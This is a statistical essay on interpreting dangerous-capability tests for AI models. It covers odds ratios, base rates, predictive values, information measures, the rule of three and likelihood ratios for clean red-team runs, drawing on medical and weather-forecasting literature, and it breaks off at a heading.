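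When scores are normally distributed, the odds ratio changes with the cut-off. Suppose both groups' scores have the same spread, and one cut-off gives test A's rates. If the developer then raises the cut-off until the false-positive rate matches test B's, sensitivity falls to about 0.62, compared with test B's 0.50, and the odds ratio rises from 81 to about 134. So a developer could report a higher odds ratio just by choosing a more extreme cut-off. According to Glas and colleagues, the odds ratio is often fairly stable over a wide middle range of cut-offs and rises steeply towards either end.

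Checking whether the odds ratio is constant takes a lot of data. In one simulation, scores came from two logistic distributions with a true odds ratio of 20.1. At one fixed cut-off, repeated samples of 50 gave estimates from 11.7 to 32.7, while samples of 5,000 gave estimates from about 19 to 22. With as few dangerous models as developers have, chance alone could easily make a constant odds ratio look variable, or hide a real change.

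### Strong associations that classify poorly

Epidemiologists use odds ratios to study what causes disease, and they consider an odds ratio of 3 large. Taking oestrogen alone as hormone replacement, for instance, has an odds ratio of about 3 for cancer of the womb lining. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio in Gauging the Performance of a Diagnostic or Prognostic Marker*, warn that an association this strong is still far too weak to separate people who have a disease from those who don't.

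Suppose a medical test has an odds ratio of 3 and flags 10% of healthy people. The odds that it flags a healthy person are 1/9, so the odds that it flags a sick person are 3/9, which means it catches only 25% of sick people. To catch 80% of them, a test with the same odds ratio would have to flag about 57% of healthy people.

A dangerous-capability test with an odds ratio of 3 would do no better. At a false-positive rate of 0.10, a negative result would multiply the odds of danger by 0.75/0.90, or about 0.83. If the odds ratio were constant, the area under the ROC curve would be 0.68, which is in the range Gneiting and Vogel call "moderate".

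An odds ratio of 3 can matter a great deal in the search for causes, because tripling the odds of a cancer across a large population produces many extra cases. Classification needs a much larger odds ratio, because the test has to separate the two groups case by case. A test with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 has an odds ratio of 361. With a sensitivity of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, the odds ratio is 9,801.

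Even a very large odds ratio doesn't determine how a test's errors divide between missed cases and false alarms. In another of Pepe and colleagues' examples, a test has an odds ratio of about 500 in both men and women. It catches 97% of sick men and 94% of sick women, but it flags 6% of healthy men and only 3% of healthy women. Pepe and colleagues consider the test better for screening women than men, since a programme that screens healthy people has to keep false alarms very low. A developer who worried mainly about missing a dangerous model might prefer the rates for men.

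Researchers also report odds ratios for scores, where the ratio is the factor by which the odds of disease rise with each extra unit. Its size depends on the unit. If ten extra points triple the odds, twenty extra points multiply them by nine. Pepe and colleagues considered a score with an odds ratio of 16 when the unit was two standard deviations of healthy people's scores. A cut-off that flagged 10% of healthy people still missed more than 40% of the sick. Anyone reading an odds ratio for a capability test therefore needs to know whether it describes the verdict or the score.

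### Pooling results from different cut-offs

The odds ratio is most useful for combining studies that used different cut-offs for the same test. Suppose three laboratories run the same test, and their cut-offs give them the rates of tests A, B and C. If we average the rates, we get a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.20. A test with those rates would have an odds ratio of only about 15, much worse than any of the laboratories found. The average falls below the curve because the curve bends. If we average the odds ratios instead, we get 81.

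Glas and colleagues describe a method by Littenberg and Moses that also checks whether different cut-offs can explain the differences between studies. For each study, the analyst adds the log odds of flagging a sick person to the log odds of flagging a healthy one. This sum is higher when the test flags people more readily. The analyst then plots the studies' log odds ratios against their sums and fits a straight line. The sum is 0 for test A, about −4.4 for test B and about 4.4 for test C. The log odds ratio is about 4.4 for all three, so the line is flat and one ROC curve fits every result. If the line slopes, the odds ratio changes with the cut-off.

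Glas and colleagues applied this to two ways of imaging blocked leg arteries by magnetic resonance. The summary odds ratio was 62 for the older technique and 376 for the newer one, which uses an injected contrast agent. Both lines sloped, so comparing those numbers directly wasn't safe. They instead analyzed all the studies together, adjusting for how each study had processed its images. The newer technique's odds ratio was then 7.5 times the older one's, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 22.

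This kind of analysis would work better for classifiers that screen users' requests than for tests of whole models. Several teams could each choose their own cut-off and measure the same classifier on large labelled collections of requests.

Glas and colleagues accept that the odds ratio is less useful when one kind of error matters more than the other, and that people who want to confirm or exclude a disease still need sensitivity and specificity. They argue that each measure has its own purpose, and that the odds ratio is convenient for comparing and pooling tests. This seems right as long as the two rates appear beside it. For a single test, the odds ratio adds nothing to the rates, since we calculate it from them. If there is room for only one number beside the odds ratio, the false-positive rate is enough, because we can work out the sensitivity from those two numbers. For example, an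 odds ratio of 81 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 imply a sensitivity of 0.90.

An odds ratio also needs a confidence interval, which is wide if any cell of the table is small. The standard error of its natural logarithm is

√(1/hits + 1/misses + 1/false alarms + 1/correct clearances)

For the thousand models in test A's table, the standard error of the log odds ratio is √(1/9 + 1/1 + 1/99 + 1/891), or about 1.06. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 81 runs from about 10 to about 650. Almost 90% of the sum under the square root comes from the single miss, so adding thousands of harmless models would barely narrow the interval. With no misses, the formula would require dividing by zero.

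## How the base rate changes the meaning of a result

To work out how likely a flagged model is to be dangerous, we combine the test's sensitivity and false-positive rate with the base rate.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Call the base rate π, the sensitivity s and the false-positive rate f. Out of N models, πN are dangerous and the test flags sπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless and the test flags f(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the first number of flags by the second gives the odds that a flagged model is dangerous:

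odds after a flag = [π/(1 − π)] × [s/f]

The first factor is the odds before the test, and the second, s/f, is the positive likelihood ratio. For a cleared model, we replace s/f with the negative likelihood ratio, (1 − s)/(1 − f). Both calculations use Bayes' rule in odds form, which says that the odds after a result are the odds before it multiplied by the result's likelihood ratio. To turn odds into a probability, we divide the odds by one plus the odds.

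With a base rate of 1%, the odds before the test are 1/99. A flag from test A multiplies them by 9, which gives 1/11, or a probability of 1/12. That is 8.3%, the same as the 9 dangerous models among 108 flagged ones in test A's table. The other results follow in the same way:

| Verdict | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger if the base rate is 1% | If it is 10% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
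| Flag from A | 9 | 8.3% | 50% | 90% |
| Flag from B | 41 | 29% | 82% | 98% |
| Flag from C | 1.98 | 2.0% | 18% | 66% |
| Clearance from A | 0.11 | 0.11% | 1.2% | 10% |
| Clearance from B | 0.51 | 0.51% | 5.3% | 34% |
| Clearance from C | 0.024 | 0.025% | 0.27% | 2.4% |

The test's positive predictive value is the probability that a flagged model is dangerous. Its negative predictive value is the probability that a cleared model is harmless, which is 100% minus each figure in the last three rows.

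At a base rate of 1%, most flags from all three tests are false alarms. Test A's two error rates are both 10%, but there are 99 harmless models for every dangerous one, so on average it flags 11 harmless models for every dangerous one it catches. A test with a sensitivity of 0.90 would need a false-positive rate of about 0.9% for half of its flags to be right at this base rate, and about 0.09% at a base rate of 0.1%.

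Clearances, by contrast, look better than they are. Test B has a negative predictive value of 99.5% when one model in a hundred is dangerous, even though it misses half of the dangerous models. Clearing every model without testing it would achieve 99%. If half of all models were dangerous, a third of the models that test B cleared would be dangerous. A negative predictive value therefore means little unless we compare it with the pre-test probability that a model is safe.

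### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that a base rate exists and that we know it. A hospital can count how many of last year's patients with a certain symptom had a disease. Nobody has such a count for frontier models, and it isn't obvious which models to include. The share of dangerous models will be tiny if we include every language model ever released and probably much larger if we include only the most expensive ones from the past year. Newer models also tend to be more capable, so the share among past models may be too low for a new one.

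For a single new model, the base rate is a judgement, and reasonable people will disagree about it. If their estimates run from 1% to 10%, then after a flag from test A, their probabilities that the model has the capability will run from about 8% to 50%. A developer can publish the likelihood ratios, or the two rates used to calculate them, so that readers can apply their own base rates. It could also report predictive values for several base rates, stating the base rate for each because a predictive value can't be interpreted without it.

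We have also assumed that sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same when the base rate changes. *Extremal Dependence Indices* (Ferro and Stephenson, 2011) uses weather forecasts to explain when this assumption fails. Summer and winter may differ in how often heavy rain falls, but also in the physical processes that produce it, which can make forecasts better in one season than in the other. Something similar could happen with AI models. If dangerous models become more common because all models are improving, the harmless ones will probably score higher too, as they did when the weak models dropped out of the ROC example. A flag from Test A would then be weaker evidence of danger at a base rate of 10% than the table suggests.

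### Finley's tornado forecasts

The best-known dispute about accuracy and rare events began in 1884. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructs it from the original papers. That spring, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the United States Army Signal Corps tried to forecast tornadoes. He divided the central and eastern United States into 18 districts, and twice a day he used the latest weather map to decide whether conditions in each favoured tornadoes. Most forecasts covered the next eight hours. He counted a tornado forecast as correct only if someone reported a funnel cloud whose path lay clearly within the district during that time.

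Finley published the results in July. Murphy combines them into one table:

| Forecast | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of forecasts that were correct. Over the whole period this was (28 + 2,680)/2,803, or 96.6%.

Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out a "serious fallacy" in the same journal. Someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times out of 2,803, or 98.2%. They would have made 51 errors, all misses, while Finley made 95, of which 72 were false alarms and 23 were misses.

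Yet Finley's forecasts clearly contained information. He caught 55% of the tornadoes and raised a false alarm in only 2.6% of the other cases, so his positive likelihood ratio was 21. His odds ratio was (28 × 2,680)/(72 × 23), or about 45. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculates that a forecaster who issued 100 tornado forecasts at random could have expected about two hits, compared with Finley's 28. Stephenson's standard error for the log odds ratio implies a 95% confidence interval of about 25 to 82 for the odds ratio, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

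Bayes' rule reconciles the two views. The odds of a tornado in any one district and period were 51 to 2,752, or about 1 to 54. A tornado forecast multiplied those odds by 21, giving odds of 28 to 72. The chance of a tornado therefore rose from 1.8% to 28% when Finley forecast one, but most of his tornado forecasts were still wrong.

The odds ratio is easily mistaken for these final odds. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a web page from an Australian weather research collaboration, makes this mistake when it gives the odds that one of Finley's tornado forecasts was a hit as roughly 45 to 1. The actual odds were about 2.6 to 1 against. Readers could make the same mistake if a developer reported that a test had an odds ratio of 81.

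The share of correct forecasts can rise when a forecaster discards good information. Finley forecast nearly twice as many tornadoes as people reported. Stephenson calculates that if Finley had withdrawn about half of his warnings by tossing a coin, he would have had 14 hits, 37 false alarms and 37 misses. His share of correct forecasts would have risen to 97.4%, although he would have correctly forecast only half as many tornadoes. The odds ratio would have fallen from 45 to 28.

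### Gilbert's and Peirce's answers

Gilbert proposed to leave out the correct forecasts of no tornado, since they were so easy to make. His "ratio of verification" divides the hits by all cases in which somebody forecast a tornado or one occurred:

hits/(hits + false alarms + misses) = 28/123 = 0.228

He didn't consider this fair either, because it depends on how common the event is. He also wanted to remove the hits a forecaster would get by chance. With 100 tornado forecasts and 51 tornadoes in 2,803 cases, chance alone would produce 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 hits. Subtracting that from the top and bottom of the fraction gives his "ratio of success", which was 0.216 for Finley.

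The philosopher C. S. Peirce took a different approach in *Science* that November. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made a fraction i of the forecasts and that somebody guessing at random had made the rest. If the guesser says "tornado" with probability r, then

sensitivity = i + (1 − i)r

false-positive rate = (1 − i)r

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves i, so Peirce's measure is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. For Finley, this is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523. Someone who always forecast "no tornado" would score zero, since both rates would be zero.

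Peirce's measure equals twice the area under the straight-line ROC curve, minus one, so it is 0.80 for test A and 0.488 for both B and C. Because it doesn't depend on the base rate, it is useful for comparing how well tests separate two groups, but the developer of a flagged model can't use it to judge how worried to be. Finley's forecasts scored 0.523, yet 72% of his tornado forecasts were wrong.

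In 1893, the meteorologist Köppen suggested comparing what happened after each kind of forecast. Tornadoes followed 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts and 0.9% of the others. These two percentages give both predictive values, and the public would have learned more from them than from any of the single scores. According to Murphy, Köppen thought no single number could satisfactorily measure the worth of a forecast. Later meteorologists kept looking for one and unknowingly reinvented several measures from the 1880s under new names.

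### Meehl and Rosen's general argument

Psychologists had the same problem with tests for mental illness, delinquency and other uncommon conditions. Researchers often tried a test on two groups of similar size, one with the condition and one without, and recommended it if the groups' scores differed. Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued in *Antecedent Probability and the Efficiency of Psychometric Signs, Patterns, or Cutting Scores* that such a test could increase the number of wrong decisions in a clinic where few patients had the condition.

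One of their examples was a questionnaire for finding army recruits who would adjust badly to military life. It flagged 55% of those who later adjusted badly and 19% of those who adjusted well. If 5% of recruits adjust badly, then out of 10,000 recruits it would flag 275 of the 500 who adjust badly and 1,805 of the 9,500 who adjust well. Only 13% of the flagged recruits would adjust badly. The questionnaire would classify 79.7% of all recruits correctly, whereas predicting that every recruit would adjust well would be correct for 95%.

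Meehl and Rosen stated the condition for a positive result to be more likely right than wrong. In our notation, it is

π/(1 − π) > f/s

This follows from Bayes' rule, because the odds after a flag have to be greater than one. The same condition decides whether the test makes fewer errors than clearing everyone. If we clear everyone, the share of errors is π. With the test, it is (1 − s)π + f(1 − π), which is smaller than π only if the share of hits, sπ, is larger than the share of false alarms, f(1 − π). Finley's forecasts did not meet this condition, with 28 hits and 72 false alarms.

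Test A meets the condition only if more than 10% of models are dangerous. The threshold is 2.4% for test B and about 34% for test C. At a base rate of 1%, a developer would make fewer errors by ignoring all three tests and clearing every model.

No sensible developer would do that, because the condition counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is much worse, a flag that is right 8% of the time may be well worth acting on. Meehl and Rosen showed that a test can separate two groups in a study and still make more mistakes in use than no test at all, but whether those mistakes are worth accepting depends on how harmful each kind is.

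### Why skill scores shrink as events become rarer

Gilbert's measures fall when harmless cases become more common, even if the test hasn't changed. On 500 dangerous and 500 harmless models, test A's ratio of verification would be 450/550, or 0.82. On 10 dangerous and 990 harmless models, it is 9/109, or 0.083. The false alarms grow with the number of harmless models while the hits don't, so the ratio approaches zero for any test that produces false alarms. The ratio of success, which subtracts the chance hits, also falls, from 0.67 to 0.073.

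Defining an event more strictly can push even measures that don't depend on the base rate towards trivial values. In *The extreme dependency score*, Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) looked at 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. They raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, and raised the forecast cut-off with it to keep the numbers of forecast and observed events equal. As the events became rarer, sensitivity, the share of events that were correctly forecast, fell towards zero. Sensitivity doesn't depend on how many dry periods are in the sample, but it fell because extreme rain was harder to forecast than ordinary rain.

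We can see the effect on each score with a simple invented case. Suppose that a forecaster always forecasts as many events as occur, and that sensitivity is the square root of the base rate:

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| False-positive rate | 0.076 | 0.0091 | 0.000099 |
| Share of correct forecasts | 86% | 98.2% | 99.98% |
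| Gilbert's ratio of verification | 0.19 | 0.053 | 0.0050 |
| Peirce's measure | 0.24 | 0.091 | 0.0099 |
| Odds ratio | 5.6 | 12 | 102 |
| Extremal dependence index | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

As events become rarer, the share of correct forecasts approaches 100%, as it would for random guesses. The forecasts catch 1% of the rarest events, a hundred times the 0.01% that random guessing would catch, yet Gilbert's and Peirce's measures approach zero, which suggests that the forecasts are useless. The odds ratio does distinguish the forecasts from guessing, but Stephenson and colleagues showed that it grows to infinity for any forecaster whose sensitivity falls more slowly than a guesser's. In the limit, it therefore can't be used to distinguish a good forecaster from a slightly better one.

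Stephenson and colleagues therefore proposed a score based on how fast the performance declines. Their first version had a serious flaw, since a forecaster could get a perfect score by forecasting the event every time. It also depended on the base rate. Ferro and Stephenson replaced it with the extremal dependence index (EDI), which uses only the two rates:

EDI = (ln f − ln s)/(ln f + ln s)

The EDI is 0 for random guesses and can't be higher than 1. If a test's EDI is k, its sensitivity is its false-positive rate raised to the power (1 − k)/(1 + k). For example, the invented forecaster ends up with an EDI of 1/3, so its sensitivity is the square root of its false-positive rate. The EDI of the Eskdalemuir forecasts settled near 2/3 for the heaviest rain, where their sensitivity was about the fifth root of their false-positive rate. Ferro and Stephenson also proposed a symmetric version,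 which gives the same value if we swap the labels "event" and "no event". This version is the logarithm of the odds ratio, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

The index would help show whether a test gets worse faster than random guessing as the capability threshold rises, for example from carrying out a known kind of cyberattack to inventing a new one. However, Ferro and Stephenson insist on recalibrating the forecasts first, so that the number of flags equals the number of events. Dangerous-capability tests don't meet this condition, because developers set cut-offs low to avoid misses. If 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, test A flags 108 models and test C flags about 505.

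If we ignore the condition, the EDI is 0.91 for test A, 0.73 for test B and 0.97 for test C, so test C ranks first even though 98% of its flags are false alarms. To meet the condition, we have to move the cut-offs, and the index then describes tests that the developer doesn't use. The index may work well for comparing the scores behind two tests, given enough cases to recalibrate them, but it is a poor way to judge a verdict at a cautious cut-off.

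### Precision-recall curves

Machine-learning researchers often respond to rare positive cases by replacing the ROC curve with a precision-recall curve. Precision is another name for the positive predictive value, and recall is another name for sensitivity. The curve plots precision against recall as the cut-off moves, and each of its points comes from a point on the ROC curve together with the base rate:

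precision = sπ/[sπ + f(1 − π)]

A test that does no better than chance has a precision equal to the base rate at every cut-off, so its precision-recall curve is a horizontal line at the base rate. The line is at 0.5 if half of the cases are positive and at 0.01 if one in a hundred is.

In the earlier example of four dangerous and eight harmless models, a cut-off of 67 flags three dangerous models and one harmless one, so the test's precision is 75%. If there were 800 harmless models with scores in the same proportions, the test would flag 100 of them, and its precision would fall to 3/103, or 2.9%. One way to calculate the area under the precision-recall curve is to average the precision at each dangerous model's score. This gives (1 + 1 + 3/4 + 4/7)/4 = 0.83 with eight harmless models and 0.51 with 800. The area under the ROC curve is 0.875 in both cases.

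In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) consider this sensitivity to the base rate an advantage when positive cases are much rarer than negative ones. They simulated classifiers of different quality on 1,000 positive cases, first with 1,000 negative cases and then with 10,000. The precision-recall curves dropped sharply with the added negatives, but the ROC curves stayed the same. They argue that people who see a good ROC curve for rare positives may wrongly expect most flags to be right. The simulation supports this, as does test A, which has an area of 0.90 under its ROC curve but only an 8.3% chance that a flag means danger.

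McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that this observation does not support a general rule that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better score when positives are rare. They compare how it and the area under the ROC curve weigh errors, using each positive case's score in turn as the cut-off. The ROC area is one minus the average false-positive rate across those cut-offs. For the precision-recall area, the false-positive rate at each cut-off is first multiplied by the share of cases that are negative and divided by the share of all cases that the test flags, and the average of the results is subtracted from one. The division makes a false alarm count for more when the test flags few cases, which happens when the cut-off is near the top of the ranking.

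Among the twelve models, the harmless one at 74 ranks just above the dangerous one at 67, and the harmless one at 55 ranks just above the dangerous one at 48. If an improved test swapped either pair, the ROC area would rise by 1/32, or about 0.031. The precision-recall area would rise by 0.063 for the higher pair but only 0.024 for the lower one. Someone who chose tests by precision-recall area would therefore prefer the test that swapped the higher pair, even though swapping the lower pair might stop a developer from missing a dangerous model with a low score.

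McDermott and colleagues also raise a fairness concern, which is that if positive cases are more common in one group, the precision-recall area tends to favour improvements for that group because its members occupy more of the top of the ranking. A developer who pooled cybersecurity and biological tests into one curve could have this problem if dangerous cyber abilities were more common. The pooled area might then rise as detection improved in cybersecurity, even if detection of biological risks stayed poor.

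The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier show that we can't tell from an ROC curve how many flags will be false alarms. McDermott and colleagues show that rarity alone is no reason to rank tests by the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits people who will look only at the highest-scoring cases, such as a team that can investigate 50 suspicious user requests a day. A developer should use the ROC curve to find what share of dangerous models a test catches at a given false-positive rate, and precision at the chosen cut-off to find what share of flags would be right. Calculating that precision doesn't require the area under either curve.

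If testers try test A on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless cases, they will measure a precision of 90%. They need to recalculate that precision using the base rate they expect in use.

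## How many bits a positive, a negative or a clean run carries

Precision describes only the models that a test flags. To describe the whole test at a given base rate, we can use information theory to measure how many bits of uncertainty its results remove on average. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, traces most medical work on the subject to a 1973 report by Metz, Goodenough and Rossmann, who worked out how many bits a yes-or-no test carries given its sensitivity, its false-positive rate and the probability of disease before the test.

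### Entropy and mutual information

If an event has probability p, its surprisal is −log₂ p bits. A coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, an event with a probability of 1% has 6.64 bits and one with a probability of 99% has 0.0145 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal, so it measures how uncertain we are before we learn the answer. For a model that is dangerous with probability π, it is

H(π) = −π log₂ π − (1 − π) log₂(1 − π)

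At a base rate of 50%, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. At 1%, it is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 = 0.081 bits. We are already nearly sure that the model is harmless, so on average we have little left to learn.

Mutual information is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy after it. At a base rate of 50%, the entropy before the test is 1 bit. Either verdict from test A has a 10% chance of being wrong, which leaves 0.469 bits of entropy, so the test carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

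At a base rate of 1%, test A flags 10.8% of models. One in twelve of those is dangerous, which leaves 0.414 bits of uncertainty about each flagged model. The test clears the other 89.2%, leaving 0.013 bits about each. The average uncertainty after the test is 0.108 × 0.414 + 0.892 × 0.013 = 0.056 bits. It was 0.081 bits before the test, so the test carries 0.081 − 0.056 = 0.025 bits of information on average.

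| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty before the test | 0.081 | 0.469 | 1 |
| Bits from test A | 0.025 | 0.211 | 0.531 |
| Bits from test B | 0.021 | 0.146 | 0.273 |
| Bits from test C | 0.009 | 0.084 | 0.273 |

Test A carries about a twentieth as much information when 1% of models are dangerous as when 50% are, mainly because there is less uncertainty to remove. As dangerous models become rarer still, the information shrinks in proportion to the base rate. For test A it approaches 2.5 bits times the base rate, so it is about 0.0025 bits when one model in a thousand is dangerous.

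Tests B and C give the same amount of information when half the models are dangerous, because their opposite errors then matter equally. When fewer than half are dangerous, test B gives more, because it rarely flags the harmless majority.

*Fifty years of Shannon information theory* (Casagrande, Fabris and Girometti, 2022) recommends the information ratio, a measure that doesn't depend on the base rate. It is the test's mutual information averaged over every base rate from 0 to 1, divided by the same average for a perfect test. The ratio is 0.51 for test A and 0.26 for both B and C. The average counts base rates above 50% as heavily as those below, so it hides the difference between B and C that matters when dangerous models are rare.

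Mutual information also doesn't measure how serious errors are. Benish points out that the news that a patient with even odds of survival has died contains one bit, the same as the result of a coin toss. A developer who worries more about misses than false alarms might prefer test C to test B at a base rate of 1%, even though test C carries less than half as many bits.

### Why a low average can hide an informative result

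A flag from test B raises the probability of danger from 1% to 29%. The test provides an average of only 0.021 bits because it flags just 1.7% of models.

It is hard to say how many bits a single verdict carries. We can't just subtract the entropy after the verdict from the entropy before it, because a flag on a rare danger can make us less certain. A flag from test A raises entropy from 0.081 to 0.414 bits. Casagrande and colleagues recount a dispute about this problem. In 1990, Asch and colleagues considered a positive result that raised the probability of disease from 10% to 90%. The entropy was the same before and after, so the result seemed to carry no information, and they took this as a fault in information theory.

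Benish gave an answer in 1999. He proposed measuring a single result by relative entropy, which is the average drop in surprisal, using the probabilities after the test to take the average. If a result changes the probability of danger from p to q, its relative entropy is

q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

If a test result changes the probability that a model has the dangerous capability from 10% to 90%, the relative entropy of the new probability from the old one is 2.54 bits. Relative entropy is never negative, and its average over all the results of a test, weighted by how likely each result is, equals the mutual information between the result and the capability.

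The base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio is also measured in bits. Statisticians call it the weight of evidence, and Benish says that Peirce and the mathematician Alan Turing arrived at it independently. Like the likelihood ratio, it doesn't depend on the base rate, and it turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. The table compares the two measures at a base rate of 1%.

| Verdict | Share of models that get it | Relative entropy (bits) | Weight of evidence for danger (bits) |
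|---|---|---|---|
| Flag from A | 10.8% | 0.153 | +3.17 |
| Flag from B | 1.7% | 1.08 | +5.36 |
| Flag from C | 50.5% | 0.005 | +0.98 |
| Clearance from A | 89.2% | 0.009 | −3.17 |
| Clearance from B | 98.3% | 0.002 | −0.98 |
| Clearance from C | 49.5% | 0.013 | −5.36 |

A flag from test B has about 500 times the relative entropy of a clearance from the same test. A clearance from test C has the same weight of evidence as a flag from test B, in the opposite direction, but its relative entropy is only 0.013 bits. Even proof that the model was harmless would provide just 0.0145 bits, because we were already 99% sure of it, while proof that it was dangerous would provide 6.64 bits.

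The same thing happens in medicine. Benish describes a study of 1,057 patients, 18% of whom had a blood clot in a deep vein. Two tests together removed 29% of the uncertainty on average. But when both suggested no clot, the probability of one fell from 18% to 0.9%. Those results supplied 0.229 of the 0.286 bits needed to rule out a clot completely.

A developer who reports bits should therefore say whether the figure is mutual information or weight of evidence. Mutual information is useful for choosing a test in advance, but weight of evidence is more useful once there is a result, because readers can combine it with their own base rates.

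### What a yes-or-no verdict throws away

Reducing a score to a yes or a no can't add information, and it usually removes some. Suppose a test sorts models into three score levels:

| Score level | Share of dangerous models | Share of harmless models | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 |
| Middle | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Low | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.07 |

At a base rate of 50%, the three score levels carry 0.485 bits. If the developer flags every model with a high or middle score, the yes-or-no verdict carries only 0.371 bits, a loss of nearly a quarter. This rule flags 95% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 3.2. Someone who reads only the verdict can't tell a high score, which multiplies the odds of danger by 14, from a middle one, which leaves them unchanged.

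Flagging only the high scores would lose the same amount of information at a base rate of 50%. At 1%, the three score levels carry 0.0241 bits, compared with 0.0210 if the developer flags only high scores and 0.0138 if it flags middle scores too. The more cautious cut-off loses 43% of the information because it also flags many harmless models with middle scores. Safety policies tend to favour cautious cut-offs, so publishing the score with the verdict would be most useful under those policies.

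In an example from Benish, 20% of people are sick, and sick and healthy people's scores on a continuous test follow normal distributions with means one standard deviation apart. The full score carries 0.106 bits about whether a person is sick. Converting it to a yes-or-no result at the most informative cut-off leaves 0.071 bits, a loss of about a third.

Data from exercise tests for heart disease show a similar loss. Doctors measured how far part of the heart's electrical trace dropped during exercise. A drop of at least 1 mm occurred in 64.9% of patients with significant coronary disease and 14.8% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 4.4. That group ranges from drops just over 1 mm, which had a likelihood ratio of about 2, to drops of at least 2.5 mm, which had a ratio of 39.

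### The rule of three

Often a developer has only a clean run of n trials and no score. If each trial independently produces the dangerous behaviour with probability p (the harm rate), the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n.

To find the highest harm rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, we set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this rule of three in a medical journal in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give the rule for samples of more than 30 patients and urge surgeons to remember it when they read about an operation with no complications.

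After 520 trials without a success, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 0.57%, or one in 174. After 50 such trials, it is about 6%, so when Gemini 2.5 Pro failed a challenge 50 times in a row, its true success rate could still have been one in twenty.

The 95% limit means that if the harm rate were higher than the limit, a clean run this long would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. To get that kind of probability, we need a prior, a judgement about which rates were plausible before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can give different answers. For 520 clean trials, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an expected rate of 0.19%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.096%. The paper recommends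 a prior that honestly reflects what people know over a deliberately pessimistic one, because cautious upper limits can backfire in later calculations.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises a related objection to adding upper limits together. Suppose a model completes 300 clean trials for each of ten kinds of harm. The 95% upper limit on each harm rate is about 1%, so the limits add up to about 10%. But if the ten rates added up to 10%, the chance of all 3,000 trials being clean would be about e^(−30), which is practically zero. The 95% upper limit on the sum of the rates is only about 1%.

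### The evidence in a clean run

An upper limit doesn't say how far a clean run should change our minds. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from July, answers this with likelihood ratios. Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one in which the model has an elevated harm rate p and one in which it has an acceptable rate rp, where r is less than 1. Each clean trial has probability 1 − p under the first and 1 − rp under the second, so n independent clean trials give

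likelihood ratio = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n ≈ e^(−np(1 − r))

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 items. For a clean run of 520 trials and rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, the likelihood ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought both rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 44%.

Kaur also calculates the evidence from one harmful output in 520 trials. The table gives her figures for an acceptable rate that is half the elevated rate, with signs added. A minus sign means the result favours the acceptable rate.

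| Elevated harm rate | Clean run (bits) | One harmful output (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −3.779 | −2.772 |
| 0.005 | −1.882 | −0.879 |
| 0.001 | −0.375 | +0.625 |
| 0.0001 | −0.038 | +0.963 |
| 0.00001 | −0.004 | +0.996 |

A clean run provides less evidence as the behaviour becomes rarer, because we would expect one under either hypothesis. Kaur finds that a clean run and a single harmful output provide equal evidence at an elevated rate of about 0.00133. Above that rate, the clean run provides more, which she stresses in reply to people who consider safety benchmarks worthless.

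When the elevated rate is above about 0.0027, one harmful output in 520 trials favours the acceptable hypothesis, as does a clean run. At an elevated rate of 0.01, for example, we would expect about five harmful outputs, so seeing one is reassuring and seeing none is slightly more so. In every row, one harmful output shifts the evidence about 1 bit towards the elevated hypothesis compared with a clean run, because a harmful output is twice as likely under the elevated rate as under the acceptable one.

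A different comparison applies if the question is whether the model can produce the behaviour at all. A harmful output that testers can reproduce is then nearly conclusive evidence that it can, while a clean run barely changes the odds if a capable model would rarely produce the behaviour in testing. Kaur warns against presenting these two ratios together for the same test, because doing so confuses how often a model does something with whether it can.

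### Kaur's evidential ceiling

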